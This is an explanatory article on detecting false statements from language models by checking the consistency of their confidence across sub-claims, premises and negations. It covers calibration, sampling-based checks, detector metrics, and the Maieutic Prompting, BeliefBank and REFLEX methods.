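# Using a language model's confidence in sub-claims and premises to detect false statements

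## Confidence scores, sub-claims and the logic that links them

A large language model is a program, trained on very large collections of text, that writes its answers one word-piece (or token) at a time. Its answers are fluent whether or not they are true. Researchers call a false statement from such a model a hallucination, but the word also has a wider use. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) distinguish factual hallucination, such as naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, from faithfulness hallucination, where the output departs from a document or an instruction that the user supplied. The discussion below covers only factual hallucination.

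Some detectors check a statement by retrieving documents. Others look nothing up and instead question a language model about the statement (the root statement), often the same model that wrote it, and turn the replies into a score for how suspect the statement is. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors by the access they need: black-box methods use only the text a model returns, gray-box methods also use token probabilities, and white-box methods read the model's internal activations. The methods covered here need token probabilities at most. They work for statements that no database covers, but they rely entirely on what the model has learned, including its errors.

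The simplest way to detect a false statement with a language model is to ask the model how confident it is that the statement is true. Models often report high confidence in falsehoods, so researchers have also tried asking about related claims and checking whether the answers are consistent. It takes experiments to show whether this detects more false statements than asking about the statement alone, but the logic behind it is simple and can be explained first.

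### Three ways to get a direct score

Direct confidence is the score a model gives when the only question is whether the root statement is true. One way to obtain it is to read the probabilities the model assigns to its next token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and a proposed answer, offered "True" and "False" as lettered options, and recorded the probability of the "True" option, which they named P(True). Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, put the words "True or False?" in front of a bare statement instead. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so the score rescales the two that matter:

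confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

With 0.60 on "True" and 0.15 on "False", the score is 0.80.

Asking the model to state a percentage doesn't require access to token probabilities, so it is the usual choice for commercial systems that return only text. The third way is to ask the yes-or-no question several times, with some randomness in the output, and use the fraction of "yes" answers as the score (seven out of ten gives 0.7). If the model answers immediately, this fraction is only a coarse estimate of the token probability, since ten samples allow eleven possible scores. The fraction also reflects variation in the reasoning when the model reasons before answering.

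Studies disagree about which score to trust. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared the scores on models trained with human feedback. They measured expected calibration error, which is found by grouping answers by score and averaging the gap between each group's mean score and its share of correct answers. For gpt-3.5-turbo on trivia questions, the error was 0.068 with a stated percentage and 0.164 with the share of "True" replies. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the reverse on six open-weight models, where P(True) had the lower error in every case. Differences in set-up explain at least part of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer the model had chosen. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question,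 so three quarters of the judged answers were false, and a habit of stating high percentages raises the error far more. Their set-up is closer to the task of detecting false statements.

They also found that the same answer scores higher when it appears in the conversation as the model's own reply rather than as the user's text, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True) and 18 with a stated percentage. This makes false statements harder to detect when a detector asks a model to assess its own earlier reply in the same conversation.

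*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) already reported that language models overstate their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Larger models do better, but unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private four-choice questions using the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% yields 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence.

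Hou and colleagues name three faults that a direct score can have. It can be wrong, as when a model gives 0.1 to a true statement about what determines a star's temperature. It can be miscalibrated. In a calibrated set of scores, for example, about 80% of the statements that receive 0.8 are true. It can also be inconsistent with the model's other scores, as when two incompatible statements both receive high scores.

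Miscalibration is the easiest of these problems to fix, but fixing it helps detection the least. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed the calibration of a model trained from human feedback by flattening all its probabilities with one constant. But applying the same increasing function to every score does not change how the statements rank, so a false statement that scored above a true one still does. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that a model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Changing the ranking requires information that the direct score does not contain, and scores on other claims are one source of it.

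### Sub-claims and premises

Related claims come from two different operations. One is splitting a statement into sub-claims. Hou and colleagues give the example of a sentence that makes one claim about air pressure on Mount Everest and another about the freezing point of water there. Together, the two sub-claims are equivalent to the sentence, which is true if both are true and false if either is false. Splitting adds no new facts, but it allows each part to be judged separately, so that a false detail is not overlooked because it appears with a true one.

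A generated premise is a claim that is not part of the statement. The model writes a reason for or against the statement, such as that low pressure has only a limited influence on the freezing point of water, and then scores that reason as a separate claim. The premise has no guaranteed logical relation to the statement, and may prove it, follow from it, or merely sound relevant.

Some systems identify the logical link between two sentences with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that outputs whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The output does not indicate whether either sentence is true. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "the service launched on 1 October 1998" entails "the service launched in 1998", but not the other way round. Hou and colleagues therefore run the classifier in both directions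 on each pair and discard a premise if both results are neutral. Any classifier error at this step makes the system impose a false constraint or miss a real one.

### What the scores must satisfy

We can picture probability as a total weight of 1 spread over all the situations the world might be in. A statement's probability is the weight of the situations in which it is true. Three rules follow from this definition.

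If A entails B, then B is true in every situation where A is true, so P(A) ≤ P(B). A conjunction entails each of its parts, so it is no more probable than its least probable part. If A and B contradict each other, they can't both be true, so P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1. The sum is exactly 1 only when one of the two has to be true, as with a statement and its negation.

The second rule gives only a weak upper bound on the probability of a statement with many parts. If ten sub-claims each have probability 0.95, the bound is also 0.95. The statement's actual probability is about 0.60 (0.95^10) if the sub-claims are independent, and 0.50 if no two of them can be false together. It depends on how the sub-claims are related, which can't be determined from the ten scores.

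The classical argument that a model's scores should obey these rules, which Matta and colleagues trace to Frank Ramsey, treats each score as the price of a bet. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and 0.8 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia". Someone who bets by these scores will pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Sydney is the capital, and 80 cents for the matching ticket on Canberra. The two tickets cost $1.70 together and can't pay out more than $1, so the buyer is certain to lose at least 70 cents.

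So at least one of the scores must be wrong. If 0.9 is right for Sydney, Canberra can have at most 0.1, and if 0.8 is right for Canberra, Sydney can have at most 0.2. Lowering either score enough would satisfy the rule, as would lowering both, since both statements could be false. The scores don't show which statement is true. If the model gave 0.9 to Canberra and 0.8 to Sydney, the conflict would be just as large, but the higher score would belong to the true statement.

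Any method that reaches a verdict has to add an assumption. One simple choice is to treat the scores as independent pieces of evidence, remove the impossible case in which both statements are true, and rescale the rest. "Sydney and not Canberra" gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, "Canberra and not Sydney" gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and "neither" gets 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. These add up to 0.28, so Sydney's rescaled score is 0.18 / 0.28 = 0.64. The check lowers the false statement's score from 0.9 to 0.64, which is not enough to reject it.

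A third claim, "the capital of Australia is a planned city founded in the twentieth century", has a score of 0.9. It is true if the capital is Canberra and false if it is Sydney. Adding it to the same calculation brings Sydney down to 0.16. The two moderately good scores have corrected the bad one, which is what all these methods are meant to do. This depends on the errors being independent. If one underlying confusion about Australia made the model get all three claims wrong, the scores would be consistent with each other, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

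Related claims also differ in how much a low score on them matters. "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize" has the necessary consequence that a woman has won a Nobel Prize. If a model gives that consequence 0.1, the entailment rule caps the original statement at 0.1 too. A sufficient reason for the statement is that Curie won the 1911 prize in chemistry. If a model gives that reason 0.1, the rule requires only that the statement get at least 0.1, which excludes almost nothing, because Curie could have won a different prize. She did in fact also share the 1903 prize in physics. High scores have the opposite effect, since 0.9 on the sufficient reason requires at least 0.9 for the statement, while 0.9 on the consequence hardly constrains it.

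| Relation between root statement A and related claim R | Constraint | If R scores 0.1 | If R scores 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A entails R (R is a necessary consequence) | P(A) ≤ P(R) | A at most 0.1 | A at most 0.9 |
| R entails A (R is a sufficient reason) | P(A) ≥ P(R) | A at least 0.1 | A at least 0.9 |
| Each entails the other | P(A) = P(R) | A equals 0.1 | A equals 0.9 |
| A and R contradict each other | P(A) ≤ 1 − P(R) | A at most 0.9 | A at most 0.1 |

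Every sub-claim belongs in the top row because the whole statement entails each of its parts. One doubtful sub-claim is therefore enough to make the whole statement doubtful, while one doubtful supporting premise usually is not.

Most everyday reasons fit none of the rows. They raise the probability of a statement without proving it, and for them the relevant identity is the law of total probability:

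P(A) = P(R) × P(A if R) + P(not R) × P(A if not R)

Suppose A has probability 0.8 if the reason holds and 0.5 if it does not. If the reason's score drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the probability of A drops only from 0.77 to 0.53. This calculation also needs the model's estimates of A's probability with and without the reason, and each can be wrong.

### How often models break the rules

A consistency check is useful only when scores conflict, and how often they do depends heavily on the model, the rule and how the scores are obtained. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested 480 pairs of the form "the label is X" and "the label is not X", where the label described a short text. The two scores in each pair should sum to 1. With scores taken from its token probabilities, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B missed that sum by 0.293 on average and rejected both statements in 196 pairs. With stated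 probabilities, the same model missed by 0.122. Some of the conflict therefore comes from how the model is asked rather than from what it has learned about the subject.

Matta and colleagues tested the entailment rule on two-step questions. Answering the whole question correctly entails answering its second step correctly once the first answer is given, so the model's confidence in the whole should never exceed its confidence in that step. When they measured confidence by agreement among 16 sampled answers, 31% of questions violated this rule. The model's self-reported confidence violated it on only 4.9%, but nearly all of those scores were at the top of the scale, and scoring everything 1.0 never violates the rule. The self-reports did badly on the contradiction rule, which requires confidences in competing answers to one question to add up to 1. Their sums were off by 5.06 on average. So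 if a model gives high confidence to any statement it is shown, asking about alternatives to the statement reveals much more than asking about its consequences.

Stronger models break the simple rules less often. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts on 50 English items. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time, and Mistral Large 10%.

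*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) is the most direct test of whether conflict between a model's probabilities signals error. Seven recent models received short sets of records, such as the track records of several news sources, and gave the probability of a claim. In separate calls, they gave the probabilities needed to calculate the same figure using the law of total probability. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated answers differed by less than two percentage points on average. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two answers were close on easy items but far apart on claims made of several linked sub-claims with only verbal evidence. On those claims, the average gap was about as wide as that between 50% and 69% for Haiku, and between 50% and 65% for Gemini.

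Within every model, larger gaps between the direct and rebuilt answers went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Potash points out that this is partly arithmetic, because two numbers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Choosing between the two answers is harder, and the better choice differed by model. When Gemini's answers were far apart, the rebuilt one was closer to the truth 64% of the time. Always using the rebuilt answer in such cases would have lowered the average error for Gemini, raised it for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and made little difference for Grok 4.7 and GLM 5.3.

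These items test reasoning from records in the prompt, not recall of facts, so the results may not apply to ordinary hallucinations. The results do suggest that a consistency check would find fewer problems in the best models. Out of 130 instances, GPT-6.1 Sol had two large gaps and Opus 5.5 had four.

### Checks that ask the same question again

The usual alternatives to these methods measure sampling consistency. They have the model answer one question several times and check whether the answers match. Checking logical consistency also means looking for disagreement, but between the model's verdicts on different claims.

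SelfCheckGPT, from Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, rests on the idea that a model reproduces what it has learned well and improvises differently each time where it has learned little. The method takes a passage that a model has written, has the model write 20 more passages from the same prompt with randomness turned up, and tests each sentence of the original against every new passage. In the NLI version, a classifier supplies the probability that passage *n* contradicts the sentence, ignoring the neutral class, and the sentence's score is the average:

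score = (1/N) × Σ P(contradiction between the sentence and passage *n*)

In the prompt version, a language model answers whether the passage supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1, and anything else as 0.5, and the method again averages these values. A score near 1 means the sentence is probably a hallucination.

Semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, starts from a question. The model answers it ten times. An entailment test then groups the answers by meaning: two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The score is the entropy of the groups,

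entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group *c*. When token probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group stands in for it. Ten answers with one meaning give 0. A split of seven, two and one gives 0.80, and ten different meanings give 2.30. For longer texts, the method breaks the text into single factual claims, has a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measures the entropy of fresh answers to those questions. The grouping can misfire. In one example the model gave a full date in some answers and only the year in others, and the method flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

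Farquhar and colleagues try to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. Their method can't detect errors that a model repeats every time. The model in the Australian example might well answer "Sydney" ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of zero, and still assign Canberra a confidence of 0.8 when asked about it separately. A check on logical consistency might catch that error.

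The boundary between the two kinds of check is not sharp. Kadavath and colleagues improved P(True) on short-answer tasks by showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. Tian and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo state four guesses with a probability for each, and its calibration error on science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065. In both methods, the model has several possible answers in its context and weighs them itself.

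### How to score a detector

A detector outputs a number for each statement, and most studies judge the detector by how well these numbers rank false statements above true ones. For example, a detector might rank six statements, two of them false, in this order from most to least suspect: false, true, false, true, true, true.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen false statement ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. The two false and four true statements here form eight such pairs. One false statement ranks above all four true ones and the other ranks above three, so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

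AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as we go down the list, flagging one statement at a time. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are false, and recall is the share of all false statements that we have flagged so far. Precision is 1/1 at the first false statement and 2/3 at the second. A standard way to compute the area is to average these values, which gives 0.83.

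AUROC and AUC-PR diverge when false statements are rare. Replacing each true statement in the example with ten gives 42 statements, with the same two false. AUROC is still 0.875, but whoever checks the list must read 12 statements instead of three to find both false ones, and AUC-PR falls to 0.58. Plain accuracy is no help here, since a detector that passes every statement is right about 40 of the 42.

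*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues in general for using precision and recall on such imbalanced data. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that imbalance alone is no reason to prefer AUC-PR. AUROC counts every misordered pair of neighbouring statements equally, while AUC-PR gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list. AUC-PR therefore suits someone who has time to check only the few most suspect statements, but is less suited to other uses.

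A random ranking's AUC-PR is, on average, the share of statements in the class being detected, so it varies between datasets. In the SelfCheckGPT data, 73% of the sentences are inaccurate, so guessing scores 0.73 for detecting false sentences and 0.27 for detecting true ones. An AUC-PR of 0.75 for detecting false statements would be barely better than guessing on that dataset but excellent on the list of 42, where guessing scores about 0.05.

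## Maieutic Prompting: explaining both answers and solving for consistency

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Qin and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to judge a statement using a tree of generated premises. It is named after the maieutic method of Socrates, who questioned people's beliefs and eliminated the ones that led to contradictions.

Their starting point was a small inspection of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. They had it write an explanation and then an answer to each of 100 commonsense questions, and read the results by hand. Jung and colleagues found three kinds of error, some of them in the same case:

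- In 41% of cases the explanation did not lead to the answer. GPT-3 rejected "Smoke is not the source of fire" on the ground that smoke is a result of fire, which is a reason to accept it.
- In 33% it gave the same verdict on a statement and its negation. For example, it accepted both that one comes before zero and that one comes after zero.
- In 35% it rejected its own explanation. It denied that butterflies fly with three wings because they have four, and then denied that they have four because they have two on each side.

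A single explanation from such a model is weak evidence. But the model also produces correct explanations, and the incorrect ones tend to contradict other statements it labels true. Maieutic Prompting therefore collects many explanations for both answers and looks for the set of true/false labels that best fits them.

### Building the tree

For the root statement "War cannot have a tie", the model completes the text "War cannot have a tie? True, because" and then the same text with "False, because". For the first prompt, the model gave the reason that a war always has a victor and a loser. Co-author Welleck's talk slides, *Maeutic Prompting* (2022), give a typical reply to the second, that many wars ended without a declared victor. Because each prompt fixes the answer in advance, the model has to generate reasons for an answer it might never have produced otherwise.

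The model then labels each reason true or false twice, once as written and once negated, for instance with "It is wrong to say that" in front. If the two labels are opposite, the reason is logically integral. It is integral and true if the model labels the reason true and its negation false, and integral and false if the labels are reversed. In Welleck's example, GPT-3 labeled both "Wars always have a victor and a loser" and its negation true, so this reason is not logically integral.

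A reason that passes ends its branch. A reason that fails becomes a question in its turn, and the model writes one explanation for accepting it and one for rejecting it. One explanation for rejecting the claim about victors and losers is that it can be unclear who lost. This continues to a maximum depth, after which the method prunes the tree until every branch ends in a claim that passes the test. Claims higher up a surviving branch stay in the tree even though they failed. (The pseudocode in the appendix has the test reversed, so that only claims that pass get further explanations. The main text and the worked examples agree on the version given here.)

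In the main experiments, the maximum depth was 2. At the first level, the model wrote three reasons for "True" and three for "False", with some randomness so that they differed. At the second level, it wrote one reason for "True" and one for "False" for each first-level reason that failed. A full tree has 18 claims. Writing each claim and judging it twice takes up to 54 calls to the model, compared with one call for direct confidence.

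Passing the test shows only that the model labels a claim and its negation consistently. A model that has firmly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will label that claim true and its negation false, so the method will treat the error as a reliable belief.

### Two kinds of weight

Each claim at the end of a branch receives a belief weight. The published version of the paper defines it as

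belief weight of E = (P(True | E) − P(True | not E)) / (P(True | E) + P(True | not E))

where P(True | E) is the probability that the model answers "True" when it reads claim E. With 0.9 for a claim and 0.3 for its negation, the weight is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. The subtraction helps with models that tend to agree with whatever they read, since a high score for the negation cancels a high score for the claim. The first version of the paper had only P(True | E) above the line, so a claim that barely passed the test still received a weight of about 0.5. In the published version it receives almost nothing. For a claim that the model judges false, the formula normally gives a negative number, and the two terms have to change places to give a weight for "not E".

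The second weight measures how well an explanation fits the answer that it is supposed to explain:

consistency weight = P(E | Q, A) / (P(E | Q, A) + P(E | Q, opposite of A))

Here Q is the question, A is the answer in the prompt, and P(E | Q, A) is the probability that the model writes explanation E after them. Suppose the question is whether Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*. If the model is three times as likely to write "Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek" after "False, because" as after "True, because", the weight is 0.75.

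This formula links a claim only to the one directly above it, so it can't detect contradictions between reasons on different branches. It also assumes that the model argues for the side it was told to argue for, which the model often doesn't do. One root statement in the paper is about travelling west from the west coast until you reach the east coast. When the model was told to argue that this is impossible, it wrote that you can do it by travelling around the world. A link based on the prompt would count this sentence as support for the claim it contradicts.

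In their main experiments, Jung and colleagues therefore replaced the consistency weights with a small NLI model based on RoBERTa. It compares every pair of claims in the tree, and each entailment or contradiction it finds becomes a link with a weight of 1. Using the NLI model's probabilities as weights gave worse results. A fixed weight of 1 is at least as high as any belief weight, so one wrong link can override a claim that the language model is nearly certain about.

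### Solving the tree by hand

The tree now contains beliefs and links that may not all hold at once. Finding the best compromise is a standard computer science problem called weighted MAX-SAT. In an ordinary satisfiability problem, we check whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables meets every condition, or clause, in a list. In weighted MAX-SAT, each clause has a weight, and we look for the assignment that gives the satisfied clauses the greatest total weight, even if some clauses fail.

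The paper's war example is small enough to solve by hand. Q is the root statement that war cannot have a tie. E_T is the reason for Q (there is always a victor and a loser), E_F is a reason against Q, and E_TF is the reason for rejecting E_T (it can be unclear who lost). The model's verdicts on E_F and E_TF passed the integrity test, with weights of 0.92 and 0.98 respectively. E_T failed the test, so it has no belief weight of its own.

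| Clause | Weight | Best assignment with Q false | Best assignment with Q true |
|---|---|---|---|
| E_F is true | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| E_TF is true | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| If E_T, then Q | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| If E_F, then not Q | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| If E_TF, then not E_T | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 4.90 | 4.90 | 3.98 |

An "if, then" clause fails only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If Q is false, we can make E_F and E_TF true and E_T false, and every clause holds. If Q is true, we must either call E_F false and lose 0.92, or keep it true and violate the clause linking it to Q, which loses 1.00. The first option loses less, but its total of 3.98 is still lower than the total when Q is false, so the verdict is that Q is false. Four variables give 16 assignments to compare. A full tree with its root has 19 variables and about half a million assignments,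 which a standard solver handles easily.

All the evidence against Q in this example comes from E_F. Refuting E_T only removes a reason to believe Q, so if we delete E_F and its two clauses, both verdicts satisfy all the remaining clauses and the solver has no basis for choosing between them.

Maieutic Prompting gives belief clauses only to the claims at the ends of branches, not to the root statement. It therefore ignores the model's direct confidence in the statement and derives a verdict from the premises. If the model would judge the statement correctly when asked directly but generates poor reasons, the method doesn't use that correct judgment.

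The output also doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose E_T had passed the test with a weight of 0.95 and ended its branch. The solver would then have to give up either E_T or E_F (weight 0.92), and would return "true" by a margin of 0.03. The original tree returned "false" by 0.92. In both cases the user sees only the verdict and can't use it to rank statements from most to least suspect. The solver also adds up weights, so three paraphrases of one mistaken reason count almost three times as much as the reason alone.

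### Accuracy on commonsense questions

Jung and colleagues tested the method on three sets of true/false questions. Com2Sense pairs commonsense statements that have similar wording but opposite answers. CSQA 2.0 contains commonsense questions designed to mislead a model. CREAK questions, such as whether Harry Potter can teach how to fly on a broomstick, combine common sense with facts about particular people and things. The tests used ready-made benchmark questions and text-davinci-001, an early version of GPT-3, so they do not show how well the method detects hallucinations in generated text. Hou and colleagues later tested it on that task and found that it had a lower F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) than direct confidence.

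Every prompting method used the same language model and the same six worked examples. In standard prompting, the model answers immediately, while in chain of thought it writes out its reasoning first. Self-consistency, a form of sampling consistency, samples 20 such chains and takes the majority answer. Generated knowledge prompting has the model write relevant background statements and use them to answer, also with 20 samples. The table gives percent accuracy on the development sets. The figures are identical in the first version of the paper, from May 2022, and the published version.

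| Method | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 58.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 |
| Chain of thought | 61.6 | 59.6 | 64.8 |
| Self-consistency | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
| Generated knowledge | 61.8 | 59.7 | 75.4 |
| Maieutic Prompting | 72.5 | 69.5 | 85.2 |

On the test sets, Maieutic Prompting scored 75.0, 68.3 and 85.3. The abstract reports up to 20% better accuracy than other prompting methods, which matches the gap to chain of thought on CREAK. The gain over the best other method on each benchmark is 9 to 11 percentage points, which is still large. Extra sampling alone does not explain it, since two of the other methods sampled more explanations than a full tree contains.

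The paired questions are a stricter test, because a model gets credit only if it answers both halves correctly. On Com2Sense, Maieutic Prompting got 68.7% of the pairs right. Its accuracy on individual statements was 75.0%, which would have given only about 56% of the pairs if its errors on the two halves were independent. UnifiedQA-3B, a model trained on labelled questions, had an accuracy of 71.3% and got 51.3% of the pairs, almost exactly what independent errors would give. So the tree makes verdicts on opposite statements more coherent as well as more accurate, as we would hope from a method built around negation.

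The choice of worked examples made little difference. On Com2Sense, average accuracy was 72.3% over three different sets of examples and 71.7% over five orderings of one set.

### Where the gain comes from

Jung and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method and measured accuracy on the Com2Sense development set, where the full version scored 72.5%.

Replacing the NLI model with consistency weights from the language model's own likelihoods reduced accuracy to 65.6%. This is still better than any other prompting method in the table, but the lead over the best of them shrinks from 10.7 points to 3.8. Roughly two thirds of the original lead therefore depends on the NLI model, a separate classifier that was trained on human-labelled sentence pairs and that the other methods did not have. The paper describes the method as fully unsupervised, which is true only in that it needs no labelled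 examples of the task itself beyond the six in the prompt.

Depth matters even more. With one level of explanations, accuracy was 61.3%, about the same as chain of thought, so asking for reasons on both sides was not enough by itself. A second level raised accuracy to 72.5%, and a third left it at 72.4%. The second level probably helps because it can use further claims to settle some of the reasons that fail the integrity test, all of which a one-level tree has to discard. Jung and colleagues attribute the lack of further improvement to explanations that drift off topic as the tree gets deeper.

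Accuracy followed a similar pattern as the number of first-level reasons increased. It was 62.4% with one reason for each answer, 66.5% with two, and 72.5% with three. It was 71.5% with five and 72.1% with ten, as additional explanations increasingly repeated earlier ones. Always choosing the most probable next token, which removes the variety among the first-level reasons, reduced accuracy to 67.2%. Letting the model write explanations without first giving it an answer to explain reduced accuracy to 68.4%.

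The more consistent a model is, the less often maieutic prompting will use the second level of the tree, which was the step that helped GPT-3 most. A model that always reversed its verdict when a claim was negated would pass every integrity test, so its trees would stop after one level. Not all recent models are this consistent, as the results for Qwen3.8-27B above showed.

### Good reasons behind wrong answers

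MAX-SAT labels every claim in the tree true or false, so a user can see which explanations the solver accepted. Jung and colleagues asked six language-processing experts to rate the accepted explanations for 100 questions from CSQA 2.0, 50 that the method answered correctly and 50 that it got wrong. A set counted as fully factual only if every explanation in it was factual.

About 65% of the sets behind correct answers met this standard, so about a third of correct answers rested on at least one explanation that the experts did not judge factual. Over 40% of the sets behind wrong answers also met it, and in over 23% of the wrong cases every accepted explanation was also helpful, meaning it led clearly to one of the two answers. A reader who checked only whether the explanations were true would often have failed to spot a wrong answer.

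Many of the questions that the method answered wrongly despite giving good reasons had no clear-cut answer. For example, one CSQA 2.0 statement, labeled true, is that football's top division almost always contains the same clubs. The solver accepted the explanations that many teams change division each year and that many are relegated, and returned "false". Both explanations are reasonable, and the right answer depends on how many changes "almost always" allows.

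In another case, the solver accepted too many explanations. The statement was "Everyone is capable of moving lower in the food chain", which the benchmark labels false. The model had written two explanations for "true", including that humans can eat both plants and animals, and two for "false", including that some people cannot digest complex carbohydrates and proteins and must eat from higher up the chain. All four passed the integrity test, the solver accepted all four, and the verdict was "true". If each explanation had been linked to the answer it was written to support, accepting all four would have broken two links under either verdict. When the links come from the NLI model, the solver can accept opposing explanations without penalty if that model does not detect the opposition.

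## BeliefBank and REFLEX: changing the beliefs that conflict most

Unlike Maieutic Prompting, BeliefBank (a year earlier) and REFLEX (a year later) use the model's direct confidence in the root statement. In both, a belief is a statement that the model has labeled true or false with some degree of confidence. A MAX-SAT solver then searches for the set of labels with the lowest total penalty. Changing one of the model's labels adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in that label, and breaking a logical rule adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight.

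### BeliefBank: a store of answers and hand-made rules

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) connected a question-answering model to a permanent store of its own answers. A typical entry is "a poodle is a dog", marked true with a weight of 0.9. People, not the model, supplied the rules that link entries. One rule is that a dog has a tail, with a penalty of 0.8 for breaking it. Two more, one in each direction, state that nothing is both a bird and a fish. Weaker rules run backwards, such as that something with a tail should be a dog, a cat or another animal with a tail. Without these weaker rules, a system could satisfy all the "if, then" rules by rejecting every statement.

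The raw model accepted both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate", although one of the rules forbids accepting both. Rejecting "plant" would have broken more rules, because the model also accepted that a pine is a tree. The solver therefore rejected "vertebrate", which was correct. But it also reversed the model's correct answer that a rat is not a cat. The model had accepted that rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linking such facts to being a cat together outweighed the strong rule against a rat being a cat.

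BeliefBank's second mechanism, feedback, puts three stored beliefs about the same animal or plant into the prompt before the model answers a new question. The model answered "yes" when asked whether swallows have gills, but "no" when the prompt included its earlier answer that swallows are not fish.

### REFLEX: the model writes the rules too

BeliefBank works only on subjects for which someone has prepared rules. REFLEX, which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language Models with Rationality*, has the model generate both the statements and the rules. The result is a belief graph, a network of statements and rules in which each has its own confidence score. For a multiple-choice question, the system builds the graph as follows:

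1. It turns each answer option into a root statement, such as "Heating ice will leave a puddle".
2. The model writes premises that should together entail the statement, here that heating ice will melt it and that melting results in a puddle.
3. The model scores each premise, and separately scores whether the premises really entail the statement.
4. The system writes the negation of each statement, has the model score that as well, and adds a rule that exactly one of the two is true.
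5. It repeats these steps for the premises and the negations, down to a depth of five.

Finally, REFLEX links the options with two rules. The solver must obey the first, that at least one option is true, but it can break the second, that no more than one is. Because all the options are in one graph, evidence against one can count in favour of another. A REFLEX rule can also require several premises to be true at once, whereas a link in Maieutic Prompting joins only two claims.

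The graphs average more than 350 nodes per question. The solver runs in less than a millisecond, but each call to the model takes about two seconds, so building a graph takes about ten seconds even if as many calls as possible run in parallel.

### A right and a wrong repair

Suppose a model accepts "a whale is a mammal" with confidence 0.9 and "all mammals breathe air" with confidence 0.8, but wrongly rejects "a whale breathes air" with confidence 0.6. Under a rule with weight 1.0, the first two statements entail the third. The three labels break this rule, and the solver can respond in four ways.

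| Response | Cost if the wrong "no" has confidence 0.60 | Cost if it has confidence 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept "a whale breathes air" | **0.60** | 0.85 |
| Reject "all mammals breathe air" | 0.80 | **0.80** |
| Reject "a whale is a mammal" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Keep all three labels and break the rule | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 0.60, the solver corrects the mistake and all three labels are right. With 0.85, it keeps the mistake and rejects a true premise, leaving two wrong labels instead of one. Both repairs remove the conflict. A larger graph might prevent the bad repair. If rejecting "all mammals breathe air" also broke another rule with a penalty above 0.05, the correct repair would again have the lowest total penalty.

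### Consistency rose in both tests, accuracy in one

Both studies measure consistency as the share of applicable rules that the labels satisfy. A rule applies when its "if" part is labeled true. One can calculate this measure without knowing whether any statement is actually true, so accuracy requires a separate score.

BeliefBank's test set has 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules. Kassner and colleagues tested Macaw, a question-answering model built on Google's T5-large. Macaw answered the questions in ten batches, and after each batch they ran the solver again on all the answers so far. Because most of the statements are false, they measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the true statements. The table gives percentages after the last batch.

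| BeliefBank version | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Feedback with random beliefs on the same subject | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Feedback with the most relevant beliefs | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0 |

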